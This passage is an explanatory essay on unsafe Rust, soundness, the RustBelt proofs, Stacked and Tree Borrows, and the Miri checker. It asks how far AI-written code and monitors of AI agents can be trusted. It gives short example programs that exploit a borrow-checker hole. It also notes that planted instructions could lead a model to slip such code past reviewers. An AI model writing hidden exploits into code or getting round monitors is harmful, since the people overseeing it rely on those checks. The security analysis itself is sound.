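# Trusting AI-written code inside safety boundaries: the evidence from unsafe Rust

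## How unsafe code and safety boundaries work

Unsafe Rust is the part of the Rust programming language in which the programmer, rather than the compiler, must ensure that certain operations are valid. Rust is used mostly for systems software, such as operating systems, browsers, servers and other programs that manage memory directly. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that could misuse memory, but it cannot check a few operations, and programmers must mark the code that performs them with the keyword `unsafe`. A library normally keeps such code behind a safe abstraction, an interface that callers can use without writing unsafe code themselves. The safety of a very large program may then depend on a few hundred lines of unsafe code. Sandboxes and monitors, which confine or watch other software, including AI systems, have a similar structure. Large language models now write this kind of code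 too, and whether anyone should rely on it depends on what the safety boundary guarantees and what can break it.

### Memory errors and undefined behaviour

A program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered bytes, and reaches it through pointers, variables that hold an address. C and C++ don't ensure that a pointer holds a valid address. A program can read past the end of an array, read memory before writing to it, or let two threads write to the same place at once. It can also keep using memory it has already released, which is called a use-after-free. A program with this error may crash or read unrelated data that now occupies the same memory (Owen 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*). Attackers who can influence that data can sometimes take over the program.

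*Safe Coding* (2025), an article from Google, attributes these errors to the many programming constructs with preconditions that the language leaves the developer to ensure, such as "this pointer is valid" or "this index lies within the array". Whether a precondition holds often depends on facts from across the whole program. The article attributes code injection, where an attacker's text ends up running as a database command, to the same cause.

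A program that breaks one of its language's basic rules has undefined behaviour, which means the language no longer guarantees anything about what it does. This is because compilers optimise on the assumption that the program never breaks the rules. Ralf Jung's *Two Kinds of Invariants* (2018) gives an example. A Rust `bool` must be true or false, so the compiler can use a spare bit pattern, such as the number 2, to stand for "nothing" in an optional `bool`, a type that contains either a `bool` or nothing. If faulty code puts a 2 into a `bool`, a value that was present may seem to be missing, and the symptom appears in a part of the program that has no fault of its own.

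Rust's official list, *Behavior considered undefined*, includes data races, invalid values, references to freed memory and violations of the rules on which pointers may access the same data. According to the list, undefined behaviour "affects the entire program". If Rust calls a C function through the foreign function interface and that function has undefined behaviour, the Rust code loses its guarantees too. The list is provisional. The Rust project has no formal model of what unsafe code may do and has not settled the exact rules for pointers, for which researchers have proposed several aliasing models.

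### Ownership, borrowing and the unsafe keyword

Rust prevents most memory errors with two rules that the compiler enforces. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through either any number of shared references, which ordinarily allow only reading, or one exclusive reference at a time, which also allows writing. The compiler's borrow checker rejects programs whose references might outlive the data they point to or conflict with other uses of it.

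Suppose a program takes a reference to the first element of a growable array and then appends another element. If the array is full, appending moves everything to a larger block of memory and frees the old block, leaving the reference pointing to freed memory. This compiles in C++, but the Rust compiler rejects it because appending needs an exclusive reference to the array, which isn't allowed while the shared reference to its first element is still in use.

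The borrow checker still works inside unsafe code. The Rust project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists only five additional powers: following a raw pointer (one that the borrow checker does not track), calling an unsafe function, implementing an unsafe trait (a trait is a set of methods that a type promises to provide), accessing a global variable that can change, and reading a field of a union (a type whose fields share the same bytes). Undefined behaviour is still forbidden, but the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for avoiding it. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust accept three reasons for using unsafe code: building a new kind of abstraction, improving performance if a benchmark confirms the gain, and calling into C or the operating system.

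*Unsafe in Rust*, an essay from Stanford's computer science site, describes two opposite uses of the `unsafe` keyword. Marking a function `unsafe` makes its callers responsible for meeting the function's safety conditions. For example, the array method `get_unchecked` fetches an element without checking the index, so the caller must make sure the index is in range. By marking a block of code `unsafe`, the programmer accepts responsibility for meeting the conditions of every operation inside it.

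Those conditions may depend on code outside the block. The Rust project's *Working with Unsafe* gives the example of a function that takes an index and an array of bytes. Safe code tests `idx < arr.len()`, and if the test succeeds, an unsafe block fetches the byte without checking the index again. If someone changes `<` to `<=` in the safe code and leaves the unsafe block as it was, a caller who asks for index 3 of a three-byte array (whose indices run from 0 to 2) causes a read beyond the end.

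### Soundness

The name for what that edit destroyed is soundness, the property that no caller limited to safe code can make a library cause undefined behaviour. Hui Xu (2026), in *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis*, writes it as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a safe function *f* is sound if and only if

∀P : ( calls(P, f) ∧ ¬unsafe(P) ) ⇒ ¬UB(P)

A safe function *f* is sound if every program P that calls it and contains no unsafe code of its own is free of undefined behaviour. Unsafe code inside *f* does not count as P's own. Unsafe code inside other safe functions that P calls does count, unless those functions are also sound. Otherwise, a bug in one of them could make *f* count as unsound. For an unsafe function, Xu adds a contract listing the conditions that callers must meet, and requires freedom from undefined behaviour only in programs that meet it.

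Soundness is difficult mostly because it must hold "for every program". For example, a safe public function that accepts any raw pointer and reads the number it points to is unsound, even if every existing caller passes a good pointer, because someone could write safe code that passes a bad one. Under Microsoft's guidelines, even a remote, theoretical possibility of undefined behaviour that requires "weird code" makes a function unsound. Unsoundness is thus a defect in what a library promises, and a library can be unsound even if no program using it has ever misbehaved. Miri, an interpreter that reports undefined behaviour on the paths it executes, can therefore disprove soundness by catching one bad caller, but no number of clean runs can prove it.

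### The array whose length is wrong

Jung's *The Scope of Unsafe* (2016) gives the best-known illustration of how safe code can break unsafe code. It uses `Vec`, Rust's growable array, which stores a pointer to a block of memory, a capacity (how many elements fit in the block) and a length (how many it holds so far). The simplified version below has an ordinary method for reading an element, `get`, and one that Jung added and named `evil`.

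```rust
pub struct Vec<T> {
    ptr: *mut T,   // address of the first element
    cap: usize,    // how many elements fit in the block
    len: usize,    // how many elements it contains so far
}

impl<T> Vec<T> {
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<&T> {
        if i < self.len {
            unsafe { Some(&*self.ptr.add(i)) }
        } else {
            None
        }
    }

    pub fn evil(&mut self) {
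        self.len += 2;
    }
}
```

Suppose the array has room for four integers of four bytes each and contains 10, 20 and 30. The block occupies addresses 1000 to 1015, so `ptr` is 1000, `cap` is 4 and `len` is 3. A caller then runs `evil`, which changes `len` to 5.

| Call | Before `evil` (`len` = 3) | After `evil` (`len` = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| `get(2)` | 30 | 30 |
| `get(3)` | `None` | reads address 1012, inside the block but never filled |
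| `get(4)` | `None` | reads address 1016, beyond the end of the block |

`evil` breaks no rules of the language. It adds 2 to an integer, has no unsafe block, and the compiler accepts it. The undefined behaviour occurs later, in `get`, whose test is correct for any array with a correct length.

Jung places the fault in `evil`, though he grants that the method would do no harm without the unsafe block. Anyone repairing this `Vec` would delete `evil` rather than rewrite the unsafe code to tolerate it. He also defines a second type, `MyType`, with the same three fields and the same `evil` method but nothing else, and there the method is harmless. The two types look alike to the compiler. They differ in a condition that exists only in the programmers' heads or, at best, in a comment: `ptr` points to a block with room for `cap` elements, `len` is at most `cap`, and the first `len` elements are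 initialised. This is a safety invariant, a condition on a type's data that unsafe code relies on and that all code with access to the data must preserve. Xu's main theorem, that undefined behaviour originates only in unsafe code, is compatible with Jung's argument about which line to fix, because the theorem locates the operation that goes wrong.

More checks inside the unsafe code would not fix the problem, because the stored capacity is the append method's only record of the block's size. *Working with Unsafe* gives a similar example in which a safe method adds 1 to the capacity. With the numbers above and a full array, `cap` becomes 5 while `len` is 4. The next append checks that `len` is less than `cap`, then writes the new element to address 1016, which is past the end of the block, and overwrites whatever another part of the program keeps there.

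An invariant need not always hold. When `Vec` grows, it updates its pointer and then its capacity, and the invariant is false between those steps. Jung allows this in *Two Kinds of Invariants*, provided that the unsafe code restores the invariant before safe code can access the `Vec` again. Programmers also have some freedom in choosing a type's invariants. A Rust project goal on documenting unsafe code discusses a type for even numbers with a constructor that does not check evenness. If the programmer declares evenness a safety invariant, the constructor must be an unsafe function. Otherwise, the constructor can be safe, but no unsafe code may rely on the number being even.

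### How far a reviewer has to look

Private fields limit how much code a reviewer must read. The compiler prevents code outside the module that defines `Vec` from accessing its `len` field directly. If `len` were public, safe code anywhere in the program could break `Vec`, and a reviewer would have to read the entire program. Jung concludes that a reviewer must judge unsafe code together with everything that can reach its private data, out to the next abstraction boundary, and may stop there. A private method that breaks the invariant does not make the library unsound as long as no public method lets a caller trigger it.

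So the number of lines inside unsafe blocks is a poor measure of how much code needs expert reading, and the compiler gives little help in finding the rest. The real `Vec` has a `set_len` method that, much like `evil`, sets the length to any number the caller chooses. The standard library's developers marked it unsafe so that callers must take responsibility. But as the Rust project's RFC 3458 points out, its body contains no unsafe operation, so the compiler would have accepted it without the keyword, and only the developers' discipline distinguishes it from `evil`. At the time of the RFC, the standard library's internal comments recorded `Vec`'s capacity invariant but not its length invariant.

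RFC 3458 proposes to fix this by letting programmers mark a field `unsafe`. Any code that could break the field's invariant would then have to be in an unsafe block, so the compiler would reject `evil` as written. According to *Stabilize Unsafe Fields*, the project's plan for the feature, the Rust team accepted the design after more than a decade of discussion, and a preliminary version exists for experimental use. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026) does not list unsafe fields among the new features in the stable release of 12 November.

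### Trusted code

Trusted code is the code that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. In a Rust program, it includes every module that contains unsafe code, as well as the compiler and the standard library, even if the program's authors never write `unsafe`. Other languages depend on trusted code too. Steve Klabnik observes in *does unsafe undermine rusts guarantees* that many of them offer a foreign function interface precisely to do things outside their own rules.

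Two reports from the autumn of 2026 show this dependence. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes faults that let purely safe programs cause undefined behaviour. A month earlier, someone reported a hole in the borrow checker itself, which the Rust project dates back 11 years. On a Russian Linux forum, the user shdown posted a program that triggers it in about twenty lines without using `unsafe`, under the title *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет* (2026) ("Errors that had existed for 11 years found in the Rust borrow checker"). The program declares a structure that should accept only long-lived references, then assigns a short-lived one to its field, which the compiler ought to forbid. When the structure is dropped, its clean-up code copies the reference to a variable that outlives the data, and the program's last line reads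 freed memory.

Owen reports that the Rust project considers accidental damage unlikely, because exploiting the hole takes deliberately malicious code. That is somewhat reassuring for a team compiling its own code, but not for anyone who compiles strangers' code and relies on the borrow checker to contain it.

### The likeness to a sandbox, and its limit

A sandbox runs a program while restricting which files, network addresses or other resources it can reach. A monitor watches another system's actions and blocks or reports some of them. Both are structured like a safe abstraction, in which a small trusted part enforces a rule on a large untrusted part. A sandbox has to hold against every program that someone might put inside it, just as a sound abstraction has to hold for every safe caller. Sandboxes and safe abstractions also both depend on private state. If outside code could edit a sandbox's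 table of permitted files, the sandbox would fail as `Vec` does when outside code can edit `len`, because its checks would run correctly but on false data.

A monitor differs from Rust's safety boundary in the rule it enforces. Rust's designers chose memory safety in advance, and it is the same property for every Rust program. A monitor must enforce a policy that someone has to devise for the case at hand, and that policy can be wrong. *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists deadlocks, memory leaks and deleting the production database among the things that Rust considers "safe". Microsoft's guidelines forbid marking a function called `delete_database()` as `unsafe`, because calling it destroys data but does not cause undefined behaviour. A monitor written in flawless Rust could therefore let an AI agent call that function without breaking any rule of the language.

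*Safety*, a glossary from the project behind the experimental language Carbon, calls program safety "often necessary but not sufficient" for the safety of a whole system. Program safety is especially important in a monitor, because the effects of undefined behaviour are not limited to memory handling. Once a monitor has undefined behaviour, the language no longer guarantees that its policy-checking code does what the author wrote.

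## What formal proofs about Rust guarantee, and on what conditions

Only a mathematical proof can establish soundness, because soundness concerns every possible safe program. Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, gave the first such proof for a realistic part of Rust, and a computer checked every step. Until then there had been good reason to doubt Rust's soundness, because programmers had found soundness bugs both in its libraries and in its type system, the rules by which the compiler decides which code to accept.

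Proofs that a language is safe usually show that a program obeying the typing rules always has a valid next step, and still obeys the rules after taking it. This works only for a fixed set of rules, and unsafe code falls outside any such set. `Vec`, for example, uses raw pointers, yet nearly every safe program calls it. RustBelt therefore gives each type a meaning that does not depend on the rules. Code has a type if it behaves as the type describes, even if the typing rules cannot show that it does.

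### A small language in place of Rust

Full Rust had no formal description to reason about, so the team designed a smaller language, λRust ("lambda Rust"). It resembles the simplified form of a program that the Rust compiler produces before generating machine code. λRust includes ownership, borrowing and lifetimes (a lifetime is the part of a program during which a reference is valid). It omits traits, and its model of communication between threads is simpler than the behavior of real processors.

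Each λRust instruction has an exact rule for what it does to memory. If a program reads memory it has freed, no rule applies and the program gets stuck. This is how λRust represents undefined behaviour, so a safe program is one that cannot get stuck in any execution. To cover data races, the team attached a record of current readers and writers to every memory location, and a program gets stuck if it makes an access that conflicts with the record. They proved that every program with a data race gets stuck in at least one execution. New memory starts with a poison value. A program can copy this value, but gets stuck if it calculates with it or uses it to choose a branch.

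### Types as claims about memory

In RustBelt, a type is a claim about some values and the memory that comes with them. The notation ⟦τ⟧.own(t, v) means that thread t owns the list of values v as data of type τ. For a Boolean, the claim is short:

⟦bool⟧.own(t, v) := v = [true] ∨ v = [false]

The stray 2 in Jung's example of a corrupted `bool` makes this false. The claim for a pair combines the claims for its two parts:

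⟦τ₁ × τ₂⟧.own(t, v) := ∃v₁, v₂. v = v₁ ++ v₂ ∗ ⟦τ₁⟧.own(t, v₁) ∗ ⟦τ₂⟧.own(t, v₂)

Here ++ joins two lists end to end. The star comes from separation logic, a logic for reasoning about which code may use which memory, and it means "and, in separate memory". The star matters most for pointers. Without some technical details, the claim for a pointer that owns its data is

⟦own τ⟧.own(t, v) := ∃ℓ, w. v = [ℓ] ∗ ℓ ↦ w ∗ ⟦τ⟧.own(t, w)

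For an owning pointer to a value of type τ, the claim is that the pointer is an address ℓ, the memory at ℓ contains w, and w satisfies the claim for τ. The notation ℓ ↦ w means both that the memory at ℓ contains w and that the owner has the right to use that memory, which only one owner can have. The claim for a pair of owning pointers is therefore false if both point to the same address, which rules out a program that frees the same block twice.

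An exclusive reference comes with the same claim, but for a limited time. Jung and colleagues built a logic of lifetimes to express this. When code lends out data, the logic divides ownership in time, so the borrower may use the data until the lifetime ends and the lender may recover it afterwards. For each access, the borrower has to give up part of a token that stands for the lifetime, and gets it back when the access is over. Ending the lifetime requires the whole token, so a lifetime cannot end during an access.

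Some library types allow writing through a shared reference, so RustBelt gives every type a second claim that describes what a shared reference to it permits. A shared reference to a Boolean permits only reading. A mutex is a lock that protects some data and that only one thread can hold at a time, and a shared reference to it also lets the thread holding the lock write to that data.

### The theorem and its condition

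The team then proved two general results in Coq, a program for checking formal proofs. The first is that every typing rule of λRust preserves the claims, meaning that if they are true of the parts of a piece of code, they are true of the whole. The second is that a complete program that satisfies its claim never gets stuck. Together, these results cover code that contains nothing unsafe.

A library with unsafe code needs its own proof, because the typing rules do not apply to everything inside it. RustBelt derives the statement to prove from the library's public interface, and someone must then prove that the code behind the interface satisfies it. `Vec` was not among the libraries in the paper, but it illustrates what must be proved. The claim for a `Vec` would consist of its safety invariant, the right to use the block at `ptr`, and the claim for each element's own type. A method that borrows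 a `Vec` exclusively must leave this claim true when it returns. Jung's `evil` method makes the claim false by raising the length without adding any elements, so the required proof is impossible.

The combined theorem, in a paraphrase that writes U(P) for the libraries in program P that use unsafe code, is

( P obeys the typing rules ∧ ∀L ∈ U(P) : L meets its obligation ) ⇒ P never gets stuck

The theorem applies only if P has no unsafe code outside those libraries. If one library fails its obligation, the theorem's premise is false for every program that uses that library, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those programs, however many other libraries have a proof. Most of them may still run well, and someone could restore the guarantee for a particular program by proving the obligation for just the part of the library that it calls.

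With this arrangement, each library needs only one proof, which still holds when the library is combined with any other proved library. Libraries that each seem safe can otherwise cause undefined behaviour together, as two of Rust's standard libraries did in a 2015 bug nicknamed the "Leakpocalypse". One let a new thread borrow its parent's data and relied on clean-up code to wait for the thread to finish before the data was freed. The other, a pointer that counts its users, allowed a program to form a cycle of pointers whose clean-up code never ran. The logic underneath RustBelt permits code to abandon anything it owns at any time, so a library that relies on its callers to run the clean-up code could not be proved safe.

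Jung and colleagues proved the obligations of several widely used libraries, including `Mutex`, `Cell`, `RefCell`, the reference-counted pointers `Rc` and `Arc`, and the function that starts a new thread. They proved them for versions they had rewritten in λRust, so the original libraries could still contain bugs that the rewritten versions don't.

### The missing line in MutexGuard

The work on `Mutex` uncovered a bug, which Jung describes in *How MutexGuard was Sync When It Should Not Have Been* (2017). A thread that locks a mutex receives a `MutexGuard`, which gives it access to the protected data and releases the lock when the guard goes out of scope. Rust uses two traits to stop threads from interfering with each other. A type is `Send` if one thread may pass a value of that type to another, and `Sync` if several threads may use shared references to the same value at once. `Cell<i32>`,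 a number that code can change through a shared reference, is `Send` but not `Sync`, because nothing coordinates its reads and writes.

The compiler infers `Send` and `Sync` from a type's fields unless the programmer specifies otherwise. Nobody had specified when `MutexGuard<T>` is `Sync`, so the compiler treated it as `Sync` whenever `T` is `Send`. It should instead require `T` to be `Sync`, because anyone with a shared reference to the guard can get a shared reference to the data.

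Jung's demonstration puts a `Cell` containing 0 inside a mutex. The main thread takes the lock and shares the guard with two other threads, each of which reads the number, adds 1 and writes the result back. If both read 0, both write 1 and one addition is lost. This is a data race, and therefore undefined behaviour, whatever the final number is, and the program contains no unsafe blocks.

Jung found the problem while trying to prove that the traits of `Mutex` and its guard were justified. In RustBelt, a type is `Sync` if its sharing claim is the same for every thread. The claim for a guard depends on the data inside it, and the claim for a `Cell` differs between threads, so a guard around a `Cell` should not be `Sync`. Jung ran some small experiments to find out when the compiler considered the guard `Sync`, and saw that the proof could not work. The fix, included in Rust 1.19, is essentially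 one line that states the right condition.

Jung points out that someone could have proved every existing line of the file correct without finding the bug, because it was "in a line of code that was not written". A reviewer who goes from one unsafe block to the next would probably have missed it too. Jung had thought the proof was unlikely to find a bug, because so many people had looked at the standard library. The bug seems to have done little practical damage, as Jung had seen no reports of programs that stopped compiling after the fix.

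The RustBelt paper, published in 2018, included a proof for `Arc`, the counted pointer for use across threads, but the real `Arc` had a bug. According to *The Tale of a Bug in Arc*, published later that year, two of Jung's colleagues discovered that the `get_mut` method did not synchronise threads sufficiently and allowed a data race. λRust has only the strongest kind of atomic operation (an indivisible access to memory that threads use to coordinate), while the real `Arc` also uses weaker and faster kinds. This kind of missing synchronisation cannot occur in λRust, so the proof could be correct even though the real library had the bug.

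### Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows

λRust also lacks the aliasing rules that real Rust will need. Suppose a function writes 7 through an exclusive reference, runs some other code and then reads the number back. A compiler would like to assume that the number is still 7 and skip the second read, because nothing else should be able to change it. Unsafe code can defeat this with a raw pointer to the same number. An aliasing model settles which uses of that pointer count as undefined behaviour, and so which assumptions the compiler may make.

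Stacked Borrows, an earlier proposal from Jung's group, gives each memory location a stack of the pointers that may access it. A pointer derived from an existing one goes above it in the stack. Using a pointer removes any exclusive references above it, and using a removed reference is undefined behaviour. The following lines create two conflicting pointers to one number.

```rust
let mut n = 5;
let a = &raw mut n;            // raw pointer to n
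let b = unsafe { &mut *a };    // exclusive reference, derived from a
unsafe { *a = 6 };             // write through a
*b = 7;                        // write through b
```

| Line | What happens | Stack afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the program creates `n` | `n` |
| 2 | `a` goes on top of `n` | `n`, `a` |
| 3 | `b` goes on top of `a` | `n`, `a`, `b` |
| 4 | the write through `a` removes `b` | `n`, `a` |
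| 5 | `b` is no longer in the stack | undefined behaviour |

The compiler accepts all five lines, and the program would probably work. The last line is outside any unsafe block, but the fault is in the unsafe code before it.

Stacked Borrows forbids a lot of unsafe code that programmers write in practice. In *From Stacks to Trees* (2023), Jung acknowledged that it had its "fair share" of problems and introduced Tree Borrows, which replaces the stack with a tree of pointers and gives each reference a state. A new exclusive reference starts as reserved, which means other pointers may still read the data. The exclusivity takes effect when the program first writes through the reference. After that, a read through an unrelated or parent pointer makes the reference read-only, and a write through such a pointer disables it.

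The program above has undefined behaviour under Tree Borrows too, because the write through `a` disables `b`. If line 4 only read the number through `a`, line 5 would still be undefined behaviour under Stacked Borrows, because the read would remove `b`, but it would be fine under Tree Borrows, because `b` would stay reserved. Tree Borrows is also more lenient about code that uses a reference to an array's first element to reach the next one.

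Jung's post *The Tree Borrows paper is finally published* (2025) reports that Tree Borrows rejected 54% fewer test cases than Stacked Borrows in an evaluation on the 30,000 most-downloaded Rust libraries. A model that permitted everything would reject no test cases but would be useless to a compiler, so the team also proved that Tree Borrows still allows most of the optimisations that Stacked Borrows allows, and some new ones. For instance, it lets a compiler swap two consecutive reads, which Stacked Borrows does not allow because reading through `b` and then `a` is fine but the reverse order is undefined behaviour.

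Neither model is an official part of Rust, so whether certain libraries are sound depends on a decision that the Rust project has yet to make. When the paper came out, nobody had proved that every safe program the borrow checker accepts obeys Tree Borrows, though extensive testing supports this. RustBelt does not fill this gap. In RustBelt, a program gets stuck when it uses freed memory but not when it writes through an outdated pointer, so a library could meet its RustBelt obligation while breaking both aliasing models.

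### Proofs closer to the real code

Later projects have tried to prove the correctness of code closer to what programmers run. RefinedRust, which Lennard Gäher and colleagues presented in 2024, is the most direct successor to RustBelt. A programmer annotates ordinary Rust code, including unsafe code, and a tool translates it into a model of Rust inside Coq and constructs much of the proof automatically. Coq checks the result, so a bug in the automation cannot make an invalid proof pass, but an error in the translation could still make the proof apply to the wrong program.

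Besides showing that a function causes no undefined behaviour, RefinedRust can establish that it returns the right answer. Gäher and colleagues used it to verify a variant of `Vec`, including its pointer manipulation. They wrote the safety invariant, which the real `Vec` leaves to comments and programmers' memories, as a formal statement that a machine could check against the code.

*Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) uses RustBelt's meanings for types in symbolic execution, which steps through a function with symbols in place of particular values, so that one run covers many inputs. The paper's stated reason for choosing RustBelt over two other formal treatments of Rust is that they did not take unsafe code into account.

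Most of these methods work on a form of the program that the compiler has already simplified, which makes proofs hard to relate to what the programmer wrote. Farka, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Corten*, start from an earlier stage of compilation that still looks much like the source, and base their definitions on the official Rust Reference. They report proofs two to four times shorter than proofs directly from the definitions, but they used a synthetic set of tests, so the figure may not carry over to a large library. Another paper from autumn 2026, *A Complete, Formal Semantics for Rust Source Code* (2026), addresses the lack of a formal description of Rust that had forced the RustBelt team to invent λRust. All of this work still depends on stating the right property, and a valid proof can still mislead if it relies on an incorrect description of Rust.

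### The compiler as an assumption

RustBelt's theorem assumes that a program obeys the typing rules. In practice, nobody checks this separately, and programmers take it to be true because the compiler accepted the program. But they have known for years that the compiler accepts some programs that break the rules. The borrow-checker hole reported on 13 October 2026 is an unusually simple example. The user jsnell filed it as issue 164250, *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, in the Rust project's public bug list. The version below follows the shortest one in Owen's account, with different names.

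```rust
struct Keeper<T: 'static>(Option<T>);

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keeper<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) {}      // may assume permanent contents
}

fn main() {
    let text = String::from("temporary");
    let mut k = Keeper(None);
    k.0 = Some(&text);         // the compiler should reject this
}
```

The lifetime `'static` lasts for the whole program run, so the first line declares that a `Keeper` may contain only data that stays valid until the program ends. The `drop` function runs automatically when a `Keeper` goes out of scope, and it may rely on that declaration. The program creates an empty `Keeper` and then stores in it a reference to `text`, which disappears when `main` ends.

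The assignment should fail under the subtyping rules in the official Rust documentation. A reference with a longer lifetime can replace one with a shorter lifetime, because it stays valid for at least as long, but the reverse is not allowed. Here the compiler does not recheck the declared lifetime when it works out the type of the assigned value. Owen reports that another contributor, maxdexh, produced the same effect by putting two values into an array, without assigning to a field. The fault may therefore lie in the compiler's general procedure for deciding whether two types match.

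The short program does no harm because its `drop` function is empty. In jsnell's original, `drop` copies the reference to a global list. When the program later prints from the list, it prints a row of X's, a different string that had probably reused the freed memory. Jsnell confirmed the problem in Rust 1.85.0 and later, and maxdexh found a variant that already crashed or printed freed memory in version 1.4, so the hole existed throughout the work on RustBelt. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers the typing rules of λRust, not the compiler's implementation of the rules of full Rust. λRust also lacks the traits that `drop` depends on.

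The Rust project labelled the issue high priority, but not critical. Owen quotes it as reasoning that a bug that has existed for 11 years "cannot actually be that easy to hit" and that exploiting it takes "an intentionally malicious Drop implementation". These are good reasons to think the hole has rarely harmed ordinary programs, since clean-up code normally closes files or frees memory and doesn't need to let a reference escape.

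The hole's age doesn't protect against a hostile author, though, because an attacker can copy a working example from the issue. In the Russian forum thread *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет*, the user numas13 reduced a program that accesses freed memory to eleven lines. Its `drop` function isn't obviously malicious. It only calls a function that the structure contains, which a library might do for innocent reasons, and the code that lets the reference escape is in the caller. A reviewer looking for suspicious clean-up code could miss it.

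Some teams set the compiler to reject any outside code that contains the word `unsafe`, and some Rust programmers have suggested that an operating system could accept only Rust source code and do without hardware barriers between programs. The eleven-line program would pass such a test. The same trick in AI-written code would get past a team that reads only the unsafe blocks and leaves the rest to the compiler. An attacker might be able to plant instructions in the material the model works from, so the model would not have to be hostile.

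Nobody noticed the hole for 11 years, but that is also becoming less reassuring. According to the forum thread, holes in the borrow checker are not unusual, and this one is remarkable mainly because such simple code triggers it. People had to go to great lengths to exploit the others. AI models can now do some of the searching for such holes, and one found another in the compiler, issue 160525.

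## What run-time checkers catch and miss

Most libraries with unsafe code have no proof of soundness, so programmers test them. Ordinary tests are bad at finding undefined behaviour because a faulty program often gives the right answer. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates an 8-bit integer from uninitialised memory, then checks that the integer is less than, equal to or greater than 0. In an optimised build with Rust 1.88, this check fails. If the programmer moves the line that prints the integer above the check, the program prints 0 and the error disappears. The Miri checker reports the real fault, in the line that creates the integer.

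### How Miri works

Miri runs a program one statement at a time in MIR, the simplified code that the Rust compiler produces before machine code. Every value still has a type at this stage, and Miri turns off the MIR optimisations because they could remove evidence of a fault. It applies the same checks to safe and unsafe code, so it does not depend on the borrow checker being right. It should therefore catch the read of freed memory in jsnell's program, which the compiler accepts.

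Besides its address, a pointer in Miri has the number of the memory block it came from and a permission under Stacked Borrows or Tree Borrows. Miri also records which bytes the program has initialised. After Jung's `evil` method has raised the length of the example `Vec` from 3 to 5, Miri's records would look roughly like this:

```text
ptr      = address 1000, block 7
block 7  = addresses 1000 to 1015
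           1000 to 1011  initialised (10, 20, 30)
           1012 to 1015  uninitialised
```

A compiled program that called `get(3)` and printed the result would probably print whatever the memory contained. Miri stops with an error because those four bytes are uninitialised. It also stops at `get(4)`, because address 1016 is outside block 7. That access would be an error even if another block started there, because `ptr` may access only the block it came from.

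Compilers rely on that last rule. In another example from Jung and colleagues, a program calculates the address of a variable `x` from a pointer to a different variable, `y`, and writes 2 there. An optimised build that then reads `x` does not get 2, because the compiler assumed that a pointer derived from `y` could not change `x`.

Miri finds data races by keeping a clock for each thread, which records how much of every other thread's work is guaranteed to come before that thread's next step. When a thread releases a lock, Miri stores a copy of the thread's clock with the lock, and when another thread next takes the lock, Miri merges that copy into the new thread's clock. At each access, Miri checks whether the thread's clock includes the last write to that memory. If it doesn't, the order of the two accesses wasn't guaranteed, and Miri reports a race even if they happened far apart in that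 run.

The order in which threads run can vary, so Miri switches between them at random. It also randomly chooses where to place memory and which of several permitted values an atomic read returns. A starting number, the seed, determines all these choices, so a programmer can repeat a run exactly or try other seeds. Miri reported a simple data race in about 90% of executions with different seeds. It exposed a second bug, in which one thread sees another's two writes in the wrong order, in about 25%.

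Rust's list of undefined behaviour is provisional, so Miri checks for violations of the assumptions the current compiler makes. Jung's *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025) states that Miri can find all such violations in deterministic programs, which can execute in only one way. A program that passes today could still have undefined behaviour under a later compiler.

### Miri on 100,000 libraries

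Jung and colleagues downloaded the 100,778 Rust libraries with the highest recent download counts, more than half of the public registry, and ran their tests in Miri. This took 11 days on a 32-core machine. Of about 1.57 million tests, 70.3% passed, 22.5% failed and 7.2% timed out, mostly by exceeding a limit of 60 seconds per test. The results by library, which cover the 59,136 libraries that built and had tests, are less favourable because one bad test counts against the whole library.

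| Outcome | Libraries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 30,651 | 51.8% |
| Unsupported operation | 12,853 | 21.7% |
| Documentation examples did not build | 4,629 | 7.8% |
| Undefined behaviour | 4,595 | 7.8% |
| Timeout | 3,478 | 5.9% |
| Other failure | 2,921 | 4.9% |
| Out of memory, or Miri crashed | 9 | under 0.1% |

Unsupported operations are mostly calls to code outside Rust. More than a third of Miri's source code imitates functions of operating systems and processors, such as opening a file or starting a thread. But many Rust libraries call large C libraries, including OpenSSL and SQLite, that Miri's developers never expect to imitate. The "other" failures include tests whose assertions failed, perhaps because the test was unreliable or because Miri took a path that normal runs had missed.

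The 4,595 libraries with undefined behaviour are not all unsound. A unit test can access a library's private fields, so it could set the length of a `Vec` to 5 directly, which no outside caller can do. The fault may also be in another library that the test uses. Miri checks Stacked Borrows by default, so it may have flagged some code that Tree Borrows would allow.

Miri has found dozens of bugs in real libraries, and the paper explains eight of them. In Rust's standard random-number library, for example, the code read numbers from misaligned addresses (a four-byte number normally has to start at a multiple of four). x86 processors allow this, as a comment in the code noted, but Rust forbids it, and the compiler may assume the addresses are aligned when it optimises.

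Another bug was in a standard-library lock for processors that lack 64-bit atomic operations. The lock identified each thread by the address of a one-byte variable belonging to that thread. A new thread's variable could get the same address as a finished thread's, and the lock checked which thread owned it before synchronising with what the old thread had done. Miri sometimes reuses freed addresses on purpose, and it hit this bug in about 5% of runs. Jung and colleagues call their list of bugs anecdotal evidence. It shows that Miri finds faults maintainers care about, but not how many it misses.

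### What a clean run leaves open

According to the Rust Project's *Miri* documentation, the tool "fundamentally cannot ensure that your code is *sound*". One safe caller that triggers undefined behavior is enough to disprove soundness, but a run without errors covers only the inputs and thread schedules that Miri ran. The following function is unsound, yet its test passes under Miri.

```rust
pub fn checksum(data: &[u8], len: usize) -> u32 {
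    let mut sum = 0;
    for i in 0..len {
        sum += unsafe { *data.as_ptr().add(i) } as u32;
    }
    sum
}

#[test]
fn adds_bytes() {
    let d = [1, 2, 3];
    assert_eq!(checksum(&d, 3), 6);
    assert_eq!(checksum(&d, 2), 3);
    assert_eq!(checksum(&d, 0), 0);
}
```

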